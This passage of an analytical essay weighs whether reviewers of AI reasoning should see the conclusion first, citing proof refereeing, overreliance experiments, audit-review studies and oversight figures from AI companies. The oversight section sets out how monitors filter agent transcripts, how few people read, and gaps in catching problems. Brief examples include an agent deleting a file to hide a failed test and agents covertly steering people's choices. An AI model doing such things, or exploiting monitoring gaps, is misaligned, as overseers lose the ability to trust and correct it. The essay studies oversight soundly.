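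This undercuts the idea that experts survey the whole argument before checking it. It doesn't show whether knowing the theorem helps them, because people who check a proof normally know what it is supposed to prove. The editor with the 70-page paper had also thought about the problem before. A reviewer without that background might see the conclusion and still not know which page to turn to.

### Writing for a reader who has to act

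Many organisations put the conclusion first by policy. The US Army's rules for correspondence require the main point at the beginning, a practice that soldiers call "bottom line up front". Barbara Minto, who trained consultants at McKinsey, popularised a similar method in business called the pyramid principle. The writer states the answer, then the few main reasons for it, then the evidence for each reason.

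Advocates argue for putting the conclusion first because a busy reader may stop at any point and should have the most important part by then. A reader who knows the conclusion can also see why each fact matters, instead of holding the facts in mind until the last paragraph explains them. Putting the main point in the first line also makes the writer decide what it is.

Top mathematics journals follow a similar order. Editors first ask senior experts for a "quick opinion" on whether a result is important, and they send the paper to someone who will check the proof only if the answer is favourable (Greiffenhagen, 2023). Checking is slow, so it makes sense to find out first whether the result would matter if it were true.

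These reasons are good when the reader has to act on a message or decide how much time to give it, but weaker when the reader has to check whether the message is right. A commander saves time by stopping after the first line of a sound report, but a reviewer who stops there has not done the review. Software that presents an AI agent's work by its outcome raises the same problem. The journals avoid it by having different people assess the result and check the proof, so someone still has to read the proof even when the opinion of the result is favourable.

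### An implausible conclusion as an alarm

Sometimes the conclusion shows that something has gone wrong. Suppose the invoice is for goods worth £20,000, with a 5% discount and £400 for delivery, and the model misreads the discount as 50%. It prints "Pay £10,400". The officer knows this supplier never sells at half price, and can work backwards from the figure. Delivery is far too small to explain a gap of about £9,000, so the officer checks the discount first.

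When the result of a long calculation looks wrong, the reviewer can find the error by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search. If there are 64 steps and each gives a running total, the reviewer first checks the total after step 32. If that total is already absurd, the error is in the first half. Otherwise, it is in the second. Six such checks find the faulty step, assuming there is only one error and every total after it looks wrong.

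Greiffenhagen's interviewees similarly say that referees become suspicious when a result seems too strong, or when they know that the author's techniques are too weak to prove it. Referees can notice either problem only if they have seen the result. One mathematician recalled a doctoral student at the blackboard explaining a result that could not be true. The student had checked all the computations and insisted that they were correct, but the mistake was in a published paper the student had relied on. Someone who had checked only the student's own steps might have found nothing wrong.

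The alarm also changes how seriously a reviewer should take a doubt about a step. Suppose that 30% of wrong conclusions look implausible but only 2% of right ones do. With the 90% author and the same reviewer as before, the chances of an error are as follows, if the reviewer is equally likely to flag a faulty step whether or not its conclusion looks plausible:

| The conclusion looks | Chance of an error | Chance of an error if the reviewer also doubts a step |
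|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 63% | 85% |
| Plausible | 7% | 22% |

With the conclusion masked, the reviewer would have to treat every doubt as 28% likely to be right. This is the best argument for showing the conclusion at some point, because the argument depends on what the conclusion is. It also makes belief bias seem more reasonable, since outside the laboratory it is usually sensible to become stricter when a conclusion looks wrong.

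An officer who has already entered £19,400 would be just as startled to see "Pay £10,400" a minute later, after the steps, so the surprise doesn't depend on showing the conclusion first. Showing it first mainly saves time, because the officer can go straight to the discount without reading the rest.

### Errors that raise no alarm

In the example above, 70 of the 100 wrong conclusions look plausible. Seeing one of these gives the reviewer slightly less reason to pursue a doubt than if the conclusion had stayed hidden (22% against 28%). If AI models rarely give absurd answers, the share of errors that look plausible will be higher. One of Greiffenhagen's editors described the hardest papers to referee as those in which a very good mathematician proves something that everyone believes, and the proof has a deep and subtle flaw. The author's record and the believable conclusion both give the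 referee reason to relax. Referees also admit to skipping the parts that seem plausible, and Greiffenhagen points out that mistakes may survive there.

A right-answer error is a bigger problem for this view, because even a reviewer who knows the subject well can't detect it from the conclusion. Another interviewee had to withdraw a paper after finding, in the printer's proofs, a serious mistake that the referee had missed. The theorem was true, and someone else proved it two years later.

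Such errors may be common in mathematics. Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite estimates that half of published proofs contain logical errors, although most published theorems are true. The figure is shaky. Greiffenhagen traces a version of it to a remark that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* made "somewhat in jest". But true theorems with flawed proofs are what one would expect if referees judge the theorem and the main idea well and the details less well.

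Knowing the conclusion doesn't prevent a reviewer from catching a right-answer error. One proof in Inglis and Alcock's study argued for a true theorem about prime numbers but relied on a false claim, that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. All the mathematicians rejected the proof, compared with 55% of the students. Because the theorem was true, the mathematicians could find the fault only by testing that claim, which a single example was enough to refute.

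Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a similar case on a much larger scale. As Greiffenhagen recounts, the mathematician Nick Katz missed a fundamental flaw while listening to Wiles lecture on the proof. Katz found it later as a referee, after sending Wiles many questions about individual steps. The theorem was true, and Wiles eventually repaired the proof.

### Predictions

If this view is right, hiding the conclusion should make reviewers miss more of the errors that lead to implausible answers. Nothing in the case for hiding implies this. Reviewers who see the conclusion should also find the faulty step faster, especially in long pieces of work, where knowing which steps matter saves the most reading. Lambell and colleagues' syllogisms had only two premises each, so they were too short to show this.

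A further test would compare reviewers who see only the question before the argument with reviewers who see both the question and the answer. If both groups follow the argument equally well, the comprehension research supports stating the question clearly but doesn't bear on whether to hide the answer.

The results will depend heavily on which errors the experimenters choose. A study that uses only absurd answers should favour showing the conclusion. Showing it cannot help if every flawed argument in the study reaches the right answer. Scoring matters too, because if a test marks only the final verdict, a reviewer can do well by checking only the answers. A fair comparison would report hits and false alarms separately for implausible wrong answers, plausible wrong answers and right answers reached by faulty reasoning, and would ask reviewers to name the faulty step.

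## The case that reading order is the wrong thing to fix

Advocates of hiding the conclusion and advocates of showing it first both assume that reviewers will read the argument and can find its faults by reading it. Some researchers think people check an AI's work when checking is easy and they gain from it, whatever the screen shows first. Others doubt that a reasoning trace contains enough information to be worth the effort of reading. AI companies also now produce far more traces than their staff could read.

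### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. A person with an AI assistant can engage with the task, by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer, or can simply rely on the AI. Engaging takes time and mental effort, while relying takes almost none but leaves the person worse off whenever the AI is wrong. People weigh the two options, often without noticing, and choose whichever seems more worthwhile.

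Vasconcelos and colleagues put this in words, but a simple formula captures most of it. Checking pays when

chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes ten minutes of the finance officer's time, which costs £8, and catches 70% of the model's errors. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, checking pays only if a typical error costs the firm more than about £1,140. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, that threshold falls to about £114. It also falls to about £114 if the model is wrong 1% of the time but a clearer explanation cuts the check to one minute.

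An explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking the AI's answer much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and even with the explanation they still had to guess the calories in each ingredient.

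To vary the effort involved, the researchers used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers ran five studies with 731 people in total and used some participants' results in more than one comparison.

| What varied | People compared | Result |
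|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but not in the small or medium ones |
| Path highlighted, or written out as "left, up, right" | 340 | Overreliance was higher with written directions, which were no better than no explanation |
| How obvious the explanation made a mistake | 286 | The 15 people who saw the path turn blue after crossing a wall never accepted a wrong answer |
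| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| Ease of the explanation and difficulty of the maze | 76 | People put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes |

The results mostly fit the model, though the researchers had also expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes. Overall accuracy rose in the largest mazes, so the highlighting probably did more there than make people stricter, which alone could have lowered overreliance. The researchers report only overreliance for the 50-cent bonus, which may simply have made people warier.

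A highlighted path through a maze is also an unusually good explanation, because anyone who follows it to the exit without crossing a wall knows that the exit is right, however the AI found it. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like. A later experiment by Lim and colleagues fits this theory reasonably well, since people found a planted error far more often in a plain chain of steps than in a plan followed by its execution.

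Reading order may still matter. After practising alone, people in the maze experiments saw the AI's suggestion together with the maze. The researchers did not test showing it only after people had chosen an exit. Under the model, hiding the conclusion might work for a different reason. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that designs which force people to think can be seen as changing how much effort each option takes, and hiding the conclusion removes the option of agreeing without effort. If that is the whole effect, hiding it should help very little where checking is already easy, and a firm could do as well with a shorter explanation or a bonus. If anchoring also affects reviewers, hiding the conclusion should help even those who have every reason to read carefully.

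### What a trace can tell its reader

Easy checking is no use if the text doesn't contain what the reviewer is looking for. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which steps of a trace influenced later ones. Two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote the traces for school arithmetic problems. The researchers deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new version meant something quite different, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on the later one. They then asked 80 university graduates which of four earlier sentences the later one had depended on.

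People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On half of the 50 questions, at least half the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9%, below chance, on Qwen-3's.

One question shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the trace reaches the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began its next one with "So first, maybe I should find". A more obvious candidate was an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting it made no real difference, presumably because the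 model could still read the length in the question.

But someone checking the arithmetic doesn't need that "Hmm". In another question, the deletion changed a line that divided 16 by 4 into one that began working out 25% of 16 with a decimal. The model was doing the same calculation in a different way, but the test counted this as a change. Levy and colleagues were measuring what makes a model write one sentence rather than another, whereas the finance officer wants to know whether the steps justify the payment. People could be good at judging that even if they are bad at identifying what led the model to write a particular sentence.

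The result matters far more to someone reading an AI agent's log to find out why the agent acted, for example whether it deleted a file by mistake or to conceal a failed test. That reader is trying to reconstruct causes, which the participants could barely do even for sums they could easily have solved themselves. Changing the reading order would not supply the missing information.

### Errors that the answer does not depend on

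Long traces create another difficulty, because many of the mistakes in them don't affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped the structure of 1,260 traces from five models, on problems in mathematics, science and debate. An AI system divided the traces into about 248,000 steps and labelled the links between them, such as whether one step follows from, checks or contradicts another. For mathematics and science, another AI model judged whether each inference was correct. In traces from the models trained to reason at length, most of the faulty steps were not used to derive the final answer.

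One reason is that these models often correct themselves within a few steps. Lee and colleagues counted about 19 local checks per trace and about six of the whole answer. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the correction was more likely to be right than the original and much more likely to feed into a correct final answer.

This makes "finding an error" ambiguous. Take the invoice for £12,000 of goods and £400 of delivery, with 5% off the goods. Suppose the model first takes 5% of £12,400, then notices that the discount doesn't cover delivery and recalculates, reaching the correct £11,800. A reviewer who marks the first calculation as wrong is right, but rejecting the payment because of it would be a false alarm. The reviewer of a long trace has to find the mistake and show that the conclusion still depends on it. If a trace contains ten mistakes and only one matters, a reviewer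 who catches seven at random has a 70% chance of catching that one, and must then work out which of the seven it is.

The natural way to do that is to start from the answer and trace backwards, which favours letting the reviewer see it. Masking the answer is also harder here than in a four-line solution. A model that checks its whole answer six times usually restates it at the end of each check, and the software would have to find and mask every restatement.

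This finding needs some caution because the AI drew the links that determine whether the answer "uses" a step. The AI's links scored 0.65 when compared with links people had drawn by hand, where 1 is a perfect match. Lee and colleagues also found that the links in the text don't correspond to the measured causal influence of one step on another, much as Levy and colleagues would expect. A mistake that the text appears to abandon may still have affected what the model wrote later.

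### More text than anyone can read

Reading order can matter only for work that somebody reads. At the leading AI companies, where agents now do much of the programming and research, people read a tiny share of that work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compiles figures from the companies' own disclosures. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, after automated filtering and AI summarising.

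The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million. People therefore review about one transcript in every one to two million, and these figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions went to a person for review. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts reviews and the other counts escalations, but both are very small. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes oversight of agents one of three things the company now reports publicly, along with the share of research that AI does and the use of computing power.

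More reviewers would not close a gap of this size. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for cases where models had reached the internet during tests, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At a minute each, one person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read those. Ordinary code review is under similar pressure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck.

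A reviewer at the end of such a process already knows that a monitor found something suspicious, whatever the screen shows first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. At Anthropic, an AI has also summarised the material. The monitor's conclusion might therefore sway the reviewer as well as the author's. It may make the reviewer more suspicious, though a bland summary could have the opposite effect.

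All this limits what a better reading order could achieve:

share of problems caught = share that monitors flag × share of those that survive filtering × share of those that reviewers recognise

Suppose the monitors flag 80% of serious problems, the filters pass on 75% of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of what they see. The company then catches 42% of serious problems. If hiding the monitor's verdict raised the reviewers' recognition rate to 85%, the company would catch 51%. Even with perfect reviewers, it would catch only 60%, because the other 40% never reach them.

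### Proofs that a machine checks

For some work, nobody needs to read the argument. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether the theorem is believable or who wrote the proof, so belief bias and deference cannot affect it. The program also rejects right-answer errors. The flawed proof about prime numbers that Inglis and Alcock showed to mathematicians and students would fail at its false claim, even though the theorem was true.

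The largest test so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, that human readers had missed even though they were right about the theorem.

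Machine checking also works when there is too much text for people to read. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through everything the agents wrote. Nobody has to read it all, because the result depends only on the finished proof, which a machine has verified.

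The machine can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose the AI model translates the supplier's contract into formal rules and wrongly writes that the discount covers delivery. It can then give a valid proof that the firm owes £11,780, when the firm actually owes £11,800. Somebody has to compare the formal rules with the contract or, in mathematics, read the definitions and the statement of the theorem. The reviewer can therefore safely skip the argument but should read the conclusion with great care, which is the reverse of the usual advice.

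Most of what reviewers handle has no formal statement to prove. A company can't use Lean to check whether a merger is wise, whether an agent deleted a file to conceal something, or whether a new model is safe to release. It can have a machine check the parts that are pure calculation, but the review is usually needed for the judgement that remains.

### Somebody still reads what is escalated

However many cases the filters and proof checkers remove, a person must still read the ones they escalate. Those cases are likely to be difficult, because a monitor has found something suspicious and no formal check can settle it. Because the three shares in the calculation above multiply, improving the reviewers' share by a tenth has the same effect on the result as improving the monitors' share by a tenth. At half an hour each, 50 transcripts take 25 hours a week, so a company could easily have reviewers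 record a first judgement on every one before they see the monitor's verdict. The time needed for checking, which is a strong objection to doing this for three hundred routine invoices, is therefore a weak one here.

Having reviewers read the log before they see the alarm is less practical in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. While an agent is still running, the reviewer needs the alarm first and can study the log afterwards. A large incident could also produce more flags than reviewers can handle. At 50 a week, they would need nearly two years to review 5,000 flags.

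Little is known about how well these reviewers do their job. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. They also cite a trial in which people chose the option that their AI agent was covertly promoting 86% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option unaided.

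Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Airport security in the United States does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. A company that adopted the idea could test reading order at the same time by showing half its reviewers the monitor's verdict first and the other half the transcript first. If five planted flaws reached the reviewers each week, each group would judge about 130 in a year. That would usually be enough to detect a difference between catching 70% of the flaws and catching 85%, though the company would also need to include sound transcripts to check whether the group that caught more was merely stricter.

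## Do auditors follow the conclusion written in the file?

Of all professions, financial auditing has the form of review closest to checking a written argument. A junior auditor, the preparer, tests part of a client's accounts, documents the evidence in workpapers and writes down a conclusion. A senior then reviews the file and passes it to a manager, as Kent, Arnold and Schmee describe. Unlike a second radiologist, an audit reviewer works from evidence that the preparer selected and arranged, with the preparer's conclusion attached.

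According to *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review* (Ballou, 1996), the reviewer's signature means that the file should stand up if another partner, another firm or a court examines it. Ballou worries most about accepting a client's innocent explanation for a strange figure when the real cause is an error or fraud, which is called a miss in signal detection. In experiments, reviewers follow the written conclusion less than advocates of hiding it might fear, but they follow it much more in some circumstances.

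### Files written to persuade

Preparers know that their superiors will judge them by the file, so they may slant it to make the conclusion more persuasive. Auditing researchers call this stylization. For example, a preparer who thinks a customer will pay its debts might open with its prompt payments last year and mention its falling sales in a footnote. In *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance*, Duh, Lin and Liao (2016) cite a finding that subordinates get better performance ratings when their workpapers agree with the reviewer's opinion. They also cite Rich, Solomon and Trotman, who argued in 1997 that reviewers can find ways to counter stylization.

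Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions*, tested whether auditors follow a preparer's conclusion when they review the preparer's work. The preparer had judged whether a client's major customer would pay its debt. Some reviewers saw the conclusion that the debt was collectible, and others saw the opposite. The preparer's memo was either neutral or slanted to emphasize the evidence that fitted the conclusion and play down the rest. Reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted.

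This is how a sensible reader should treat Yudkowsky's clever arguer, and it suggests that experienced reviewers can be wary of a conclusion even when they see it. But the result is about reliance, not accuracy. A preparer can write a slanted memo for a correct conclusion, and a reviewer who discounts it will then be further from the truth. The result also implies that a preparer could more easily get a wrong conclusion past a reviewer by writing in a neutral tone.

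A file can be slanted by what the preparer never looked for, and reviewers can discount a slant only if they can see it. Duh and colleagues asked 78 auditors to assess a client's explanation for a change in the money its customers owed. Some auditors knew that their supervisor tended to trust such explanations, and others knew that their supervisor tended to doubt them. When they expected to discuss the work face to face, auditors with a sceptical supervisor searched for more evidence against the explanation and less evidence for it than those with a trusting supervisor. Review by email narrowed this difference, but the auditors' judgements still shifted toward the supervisor's view. Hiding the conclusion would not help much here, because the supervisor's opinion has already shaped the file. The supervisor may also mistake the file's agreement with that opinion for independent support.

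A firm could instead prescribe how preparers justify their conclusions. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, compared three formats, including a supporting memo and a balanced one, in a case based on a real client that had suffered a fraud. They found that format can affect judgements.

Being alert to slanting doesn't always help reviewers. *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers* (Tan and Trotman, 2003) examined errors in the preparer's conclusion separately from errors in the documentation. How well reviewers detected each kind depended on which kind the preparer had emphasised, the reviewer's rank and how sensitive the reviewer was to slanting. Reviewers' expectations about what to look for helped in some combinations of these factors and hindered in others. Separating the two kinds of error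 matters because a documentation error, like a right-answer error, can lie behind a correct conclusion.

### When the reviewer knows that the preparer is biased

Frank and Hoffman (2015), in *How Audit Reviewers Respond to an Audit Preparer's Affective Bias*, measured more clearly how far reviewers follow a conclusion. They gave managers a preparer's judgement that did not seem to fit the evidence in the workpapers. The American Accounting Association's *Audit reviews aren't as effective as generally thought* describes the set-up. The 119 participants came from two of the four largest accounting firms and had over nine years' experience on average. They read about a manufacturer of electronic components whose main competitor had developed a possibly better product that would sell for about 20% less. The manufacturer's unsold stock might therefore be worth less than its accounts showed, and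 the managers had to say how much to write off.

Half the managers saw a preparer's conclusion that no write-down was necessary, and half saw a recommendation to write off $1.2 million. Within each half, some also learned how the preparer felt about the client's controller, the executive in charge of its accounts. The preparer who wanted no write-down had worked with the controller at another company and really liked him. The preparer who wanted the large one had found him arrogant and extremely unpleasant. The managers' own average write-downs were as follows:

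| The preparer recommended | Managers told nothing about the controller | Managers told of the preparer's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| No write-down | $119,200 | $42,000 |
| $1.2 million | $183,103 | $357,333 |
| Difference between the two rows | $63,903 | $315,333 |

The two recommendations were $1.2 million apart. Managers who knew nothing about the preparer's feelings ended up only about $64,000 apart, or 5% of that gap, which was not a statistically significant difference. So when the conclusion conflicted with the evidence, these reviewers mostly followed the evidence. This is strong evidence against the idea that a visible conclusion always sways reviewers, although the background was only about 500 words long and the conflict may have been easier to spot than in a real file.

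Managers who had good reason to distrust the preparer should have moved less, but they moved 26% of the distance, about five times as far. In a supplementary experiment, 38 of 40 experienced auditors saw at least some chance that a preparer's feelings would distort the judgement, and 27 put the chance at 50% or more.

Frank and Hoffman's explanation is "ironic rebound". A person who tries to ignore something has to keep checking that they are ignoring it, which keeps it in mind. Jurors told to disregard evidence can have the same problem. If this explanation is right, warning reviewers about a biased author could backfire, and hiding the conclusion should work better because there would be nothing to suppress.

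The managers may instead have picked up the preparer's feelings second-hand, warming to a pleasant controller or turning against an unpleasant one. Frank and Hoffman think this may add to the effect in real audits. If so, masking the recommendation would not fix the problem, and the firm should keep gossip about the controller from the managers instead. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a group that heard the gossip but saw no recommendation, and every group in this experiment saw one. We therefore also can't tell what the managers would have written off without a recommendation, so the 5% might come from one recommendation or from both.

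Tan and Yip-Ow's reviewers did discount a suspicious author, which seems to contradict this result. Perhaps a slanted memo makes the correction easier, because the reviewer can give the neglected evidence its proper weight. A remark about a pleasant controller doesn't show how much to correct. Rebound theory predicts the most trouble when people are unsure how much to discount.

Auditors responded more sensibly to an author's status. Gold, Kadous and Leiby (2022), in *Does Status Equal Substance?*, asked 170 experienced auditors in the Netherlands to review a valuation specialist's report. The client wanted to value an asset using an aggressively low discount rate, which makes future income look more valuable today. The report either agreed with the client, with strong or weak support for its conclusion, or disagreed, with strong support. The researchers also varied the specialist's status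 through details such as a seat on the board of a national charity, which other auditors had rated as a sign of status but a poor sign of competence.

Auditors thought the high-status specialist more competent, and they relied more on that specialist's well-supported disagreement with the client. High status did not make them rely more on weakly supported agreement, although Gold and colleagues had predicted that it would. In a follow-up experiment, poor work made a high-status specialist less credible than a moderate-status one. The auditors evidently read the justification even when the conclusion came from a prestigious specialist. They were less careful when the support was strong and the specialist agreed with the client. In that case, high status raised their opinion of the specialist's competence and led them to accept lower rates.

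### Explanations that the file leaves out

A reviewer can reject a conclusion for not following from the evidence in the file, but finding a fraud often means thinking of a cause that isn't in the file. Suppose a bank's interest income has jumped, the bank says it made more loans, and the preparer writes that this is reasonable. The reviewer has to ask what else could produce the same jump, such as loans that don't exist. In *Effects of the preparer's justification on the reviewer's hypothesis generation and judgment*, Yip-Ow and Tan (2000) examined how the preparer's case affects the alternatives a reviewer thinks of. Earlier studies that Ballou reviews found that preparers themselves rarely look for alternatives unless someone tells them to.

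The reviewer's role may help auditors avoid simply following the conclusion in the file. Ballou cites an experiment by Libby and Trotman in which reviewers recalled more of the information that conflicted with the preparer's conclusion than of the information that supported it. These reviewers apparently treated the conclusion as something to test.

Ballou then tested two ways of helping reviewers who specialised in financial services. Some received a decision aid meant to help them recall relevant knowledge, and some had to write review notes, the usual written comments on what a preparer should fix. The aid made reviewers less likely to accept a wrong explanation, while having to write notes made them more likely to. When reviewers had both, the two effects cancelled out. Ballou suggests that writing notes used up attention the reviewers needed to consider alternatives.

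This suggests that commit-then-reveal could cause the misses it is supposed to prevent if marking every step takes too much attention. A form that prompts reviewers to consider other causes would be closer to Ballou's aid. However, Ballou's results cover only wrong acceptances, so the aid may have worked partly by making reviewers stricter.

### Learning the answer before or after the evidence

None of these experiments hid the preparer's conclusion from any group of reviewers. They compared different conclusions, or different ways of presenting a conclusion, so they can measure how far reviewers follow it but not whether reviewers would catch more errors without seeing it. Two experiments in which auditors evaluated evidence themselves come closer to testing this, because they changed what the auditors knew or did before judging the evidence.

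Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, told auditors a partner's view on whether a company could stay in business, either before or after they evaluated the evidence. Those who heard it first rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgements were also closer to it. Both groups knew the view before giving a final judgement, so ordinary deference to the partner can't explain the difference, which is leaning in the sense used for the finance officer.

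However, a partner is the auditor's boss, while a preparer is usually junior to the reviewer, so a preparer's conclusion may have less influence. The experiment also measures agreement with the partner, not accuracy. It should still worry firms that auditors didn't anticipate the effect of timing. In a second experiment, they expected subordinates to agree with a supervisor's view, but didn't expect earlier knowledge of that view to increase agreement.

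Hiding other people's views wouldn't remove the problem altogether. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports that people choosing between two options distort new information to favour the one they already prefer. Auditors did this less than salespeople, but holding them accountable, as a supervisor's review would, did not reduce it. A reviewer who reads a file with the conclusion masked may still form a preference early and interpret the rest in its favour.

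Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, tested whether a welcome result makes a poor method look better. They had 67 auditors check a bank's interest income by multiplying its average loans by its average interest rate, then comparing the answer with the bank's own figure. The test was weak because it used only the balances at the start and end of the year. For some auditors, the answer was $146,200 away from the bank's figure, which was too little to matter. For others, it was $792,300 away, which suggested a misstatement. The auditors then did a more detailed test, by quarter and type of loan, which suggested a misstatement for everyone. They rated the strength of the evidence from 1 to 7:

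| Result of the weak test | Weak test, first rating | Detailed test | Weak test, second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Significant difference | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The weak test was the same in both groups, yet auditors rated it a point higher when it gave the bank a clean result. The clean-result group rated it about as highly as they later rated the detailed test, while auditors with the unwelcome result saw a clear difference in quality between the two. This resembles the 1983 belief-bias experiment, in which validity made no difference when the conclusion was believable. The comparison is imperfect because the detailed test gave both groups an unwelcome result, which may have lowered its rating. But surprise at that result can't fully explain why the clean-result group later lowered its rating of the weak test, because similar auditors whose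 detailed test confirmed the clean result also lowered theirs, from 3.7 to 3.1.

In a second experiment, half of 84 auditors had to list at least one weakness of the method before they calculated the result. When the result came out clean, they rated the evidence at 3.3, compared with 4.1 for those who had not made a list. This is the best support in these audit experiments for judging the argument before seeing the conclusion. It doesn't test reading order, because nobody listed weaknesses after seeing the result, so the listing may matter more than the timing. All the auditors also had the same weak method, so listing weaknesses might have made them equally harsh about a strong one.

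Ninety auditing students did the same exercise, and it made no difference to their ratings (2.8 with the list and 2.9 without). Glover and colleagues conclude that the auditors already knew why the method was weak but needed a prompt to use that knowledge, while the students lacked the knowledge. If so, hiding a conclusion will do little to help a reviewer who can't judge the steps.

Auditors in these experiments worked alone. In practice a reviewer might catch the mistake, but review had evidently not removed the problem in the real audit files that an official panel examined in 2000. Glover and colleagues cite the panel's finding that this kind of test was too weak about 20% of the time when auditors used it as their main evidence.

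### Forms filled in with last year's answers

Audit firms often give their staff workpapers that already contain last year's ratings and evidence. Last year's rating is therefore already entered before the auditor looks at this year's facts, and it stays unless the auditor changes it. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, studied how this affected 111 junior auditors with an average of 14 months' experience. The auditors rated 19 risks at a client, of which eight had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. Half the auditors had pre-filled forms and half had blank ones, but all of them could consult last year's ratings in a separate file.

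Auditors with pre-filled forms identified fewer of the changes but were more accurate about the risks that had not changed. If altering a rating counts as raising a flag, pre-filling lowered both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. At least part of this effect seems to be a higher threshold for altering a rating, so a firm whose clients rarely change could reasonably prefer the pre-filled form.

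Bonner and Majors think auditors keep the old rating for three reasons. When unsure, auditors may take its presence to mean that the firm accepts it. They may also expect to regret a mistake less if they left it alone than if they made it themselves, and leaving the rating alone saves effort. An earlier study reminded auditors to be sceptical and not to rely on previous audits, but the reminders did not work. Bonner and Majors instead added a note in which the firm's leaders asked auditors to get the direction of any change right without worrying about the exact number. The leaders explained that correctly raising a rating makes the audit more likely to catch misstatements, and that correctly lowering one saves time.

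With the note, auditors using pre-filled forms identified changes about as well as those who had blank forms and no note. They were no less accurate about the unchanged risks, so the note seems to have helped them tell changed risks from unchanged ones, not merely made them more willing to change ratings. But there were only five unchanged risks, so a small drop in accuracy on them would be easy to miss. Bonner and Majors say the note fully removed the harm from pre-filling, which is a little strong. The evidence that it narrowed the gap between the two kinds of form was only marginally significant, and some of the gap may remain.

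The note and the blank form both worked without hiding anything. Auditors with blank forms could still look up last year's ratings, but they had to enter their own. An AI model that drafts a workpaper also fills in an answer before the auditor has chosen one. Leaving the answer blank and putting the model's draft in a separate file would be much easier than masking every trace of its conclusion. But a draft based on this year's facts should be right more often than a copy of last year's ratings, so auditors would lose more by ignoring it.

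## Do judges and forensic examiners follow the conclusion put before them?

In Utah, a police officer who wants a search warrant fills in an online form, and the software copies much of the officer's wording into a draft warrant for a judge to sign. Much like an auditor with a pre-filled form, the judge is given an answer that stands unless the judge changes it. Courts keep unusually good records of this kind of review, and some forensic laboratories have tried hiding the first examiner's conclusion from reviewers.

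### Search warrants approved in three minutes

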